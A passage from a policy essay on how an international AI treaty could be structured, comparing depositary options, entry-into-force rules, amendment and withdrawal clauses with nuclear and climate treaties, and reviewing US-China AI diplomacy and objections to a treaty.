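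The nuclear comparison suggests making the IAEA Director General the depositary of an AI treaty. Negotiators could appoint him, but the agency would also need the authority to accept. Its Statute does not mention acting as depositary for other treaties, and it limits the agency's purposes to atomic energy. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of nuclear weapons because it fell outside the work that states had given the organization. A government that disliked the AI treaty could use the same reasoning to challenge the IAEA's role.

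The Director General could probably still serve as depositary if the agency's members agreed, since receiving documents is a small administrative service and the Statute does not forbid it. Amending the Statute to remove all doubt would require two thirds of the members, or 122 of 182, to accept the change. The AI treaty seems to gain little from having the Director General as depositary, because the agency's inspectors specialize in uranium and the appointment would not give them any authority over chips.

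The UN Secretary-General seems the best choice of depositary for an AI treaty. He already keeps the Chemical Weapons Convention while a separate organisation does the inspections, and an AI treaty could divide the work the same way. But he normally accepts only treaties of worldwide interest, usually ones that the General Assembly or a UN conference has adopted. A pact that the United States and China negotiated alone might not qualify, though it would hardly need a depositary until other countries began to join.

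### When the treaty would start to bind

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Text agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 18 states, including three of five named powers | 1956 | 1957 |
| NPT | The three depositary governments and 40 other states | 1968 | 1970 |
| Original physical protection convention | 21 states | 1979 | 1987 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 states on a list | 1996 | Not in force |
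| Paris Agreement on climate change | 55 parties with 55% of global emissions | 2015 | 2016 |

A treaty that takes effect after a set number of ratifications, like the 21 required for the physical protection convention, lets willing governments begin without waiting for the others. This works reasonably well when the duty is to guard one's own material. A limit on AI training would be harder to bring about this way, because 21 countries without a leading AI developer could bring the treaty into force without restricting any of the leading developers.

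The 1996 test ban treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, has the opposite problem. To keep any important state from staying out, its negotiators listed 44 states with nuclear reactors and required all of them to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. Any one of them can therefore block it. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 had not ratified, including the United States and China, which have only signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, with 48 votes in favour of the 67 needed.

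An AI treaty could enter into force once the United States, China and, say, twenty other countries had ratified it. The NPT had a similar rule and entered into force 20 months after it opened for signature. The United States and China could each block the treaty, but a limit on the most advanced AI would achieve little if either stayed out. Any other country named in the rule would also gain a veto, so the treaty should name only countries whose absence would defeat it.

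Negotiators could instead copy the Paris Agreement's 55% rule for entry into force, but count computing capacity rather than emissions. American companies own most of that capacity, so if the treaty counted it by the owner's nationality, the treaty could take effect without China but not without the United States. Beijing would be unlikely to accept that.

Any delay would also weaken a limit written in FLOP. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given ability would fall about sixfold in the 20 months the NPT took to enter into force, and by a factor of about 177,000 in the eleven years the physical protection Amendment took. The trend is unlikely to hold for that long, but a threshold fixed at signature could be out of date before the treaty took effect.

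When states sign an AI treaty, they could set up a commission to register chips and train inspectors before the treaty enters into force. The nuclear test ban has a similar commission in Vienna. Although the ban is not in force, the commission already runs most of the planned network of monitoring stations, and the network has detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

### Changing the rules and leaving

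The website's draft would let some rules be changed faster than others. If waiting would be dangerous, the agency's Director-General could change the FLOP limits immediately for 30 days, and a majority of the council could then keep the change in place. An amendment to the articles would need every party's acceptance. If the council recommended the amendment, parties that didn't respond within 90 days would be counted as accepting it, but one objection would still block it.

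No head of the IAEA has ever had such power over what states may do. A parliament might approve a limit of 10^24 FLOP and find a month later that an official in another country had lowered it. Some such arrangement is probably unavoidable because AI develops so fast, but negotiators could make it more acceptable by setting a range in the treaty and letting the Director-General change the limit only within that range.

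Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China amend the whole agreement between themselves. The other parties could suggest changes, but the two countries would not have to adopt them. The physical protection convention has two versions in force at once, and this arrangement would avoid that. Two versions would be worse in an AI treaty, because developers could move to wherever the older limit on training applied. Even so, few governments would sign an agreement that two others could rewrite.

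Both texts adopt the NPT's "extraordinary events" clause for withdrawal, which leaves room for the same dispute over whether a state's reasons are good enough, but they lengthen the notice period to twelve months. During that year, the departing state would have to disable its large chip clusters or place them under control approved by the other parties. It could still face Protective Actions after it left.

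A small country leaving the treaty might comply with a requirement to give up its data centres, but the United States or China would not, and no one could force either to do so. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as off-switches that each power could use on the other's chips, but the same two governments would have to agree to install them.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

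One AI treaty does have a depositary. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council's Secretary General receives the ratifications and tells the other states about them. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council members, and a party can leave at about three months' notice.

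The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI has complete final clauses, but it does little about the dangers that worry MIRI. Parties promise to ensure that AI activities are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they report on their progress to a conference of the parties. The convention does not limit AI training or provide for international inspectors. It excludes national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. The United States signed it in September 2024 under President Biden.

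President Trump has preferred promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Because its parties are a president and companies, a depositary has no ratifications to receive, and other governments have no right to complain if a company ignores it.

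Talks on AI between the United States and China have gone further than before but have not produced a treaty. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the two governments agreed to continue talking about AI, according to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026). American media reported that the summit's topics were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups.

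Relations then got worse. In July, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) described both governments as restricting each other's models. Washington was using export controls to decide who could have the most capable American models, while Beijing was moving towards requiring its best models to stay closed. The Chinese requirement could nonetheless help a treaty on protecting weights, because China would then share the American interest in guarding them.

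By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). These measures resemble the early stages, such as secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, that Scher and colleagues imagine before their full agreement. However, a government could stop using the channel or attending the dialogue without breaking any treaty.

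Official support for an international agency comes mostly from elsewhere, including the countries behind Finland's joint statement. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed his country's own plan, a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Two months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

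### The case against a treaty

Kratsios objects to the institution, while Trump objects to slowing down at all. In September 2026 Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. A government that expects to win a race has a reason to refuse limits, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, which they estimate at about six months over the nearest Chinese company. If that estimate is right, the United States would give up less than its leaders suppose, but a unilateral pause would also gain very little time.

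Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. A threat might get China to negotiate, but an agreement signed under pressure gives it a reason to cheat later. An equal limit on both countries, like the one at 10^24 FLOP, would address China's objection better than a freeze on each country's current position.

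Other critics think governments should not seek a treaty now. Before the Beijing summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, advised the two leaders to build a common understanding of the risks rather than negotiate specific outcomes. Their later article, *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander), warns against treating the dialogue as arms control. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to compare ways of testing models and reducing risks. They would exclude export controls and open-source models from the talks because a quarrel over either could end them.

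This is sensible advice for a first meeting, but it leaves out open models, and a dangerous model that anyone can download is a problem for both countries. The Wire China instead treats open models as the most promising place to begin. Anyone can examine published weights, so each side could check whether the other's released models met an agreed standard without sending inspectors or trusting a declaration. A model that failed the check would already be public, so the two governments would also have to agree on tests to run before release.

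Some objections would remain even if the United States and China both wanted a treaty. An agency that tracks chips, reads training code and watches researchers could become a tool of repression, and Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries some of this risk. They reply that the present race is more dangerous, because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. That reply depends on superintelligence being close. Someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, would see little benefit in permanent surveillance and could reasonably prefer the narrower duty to guard model weights.
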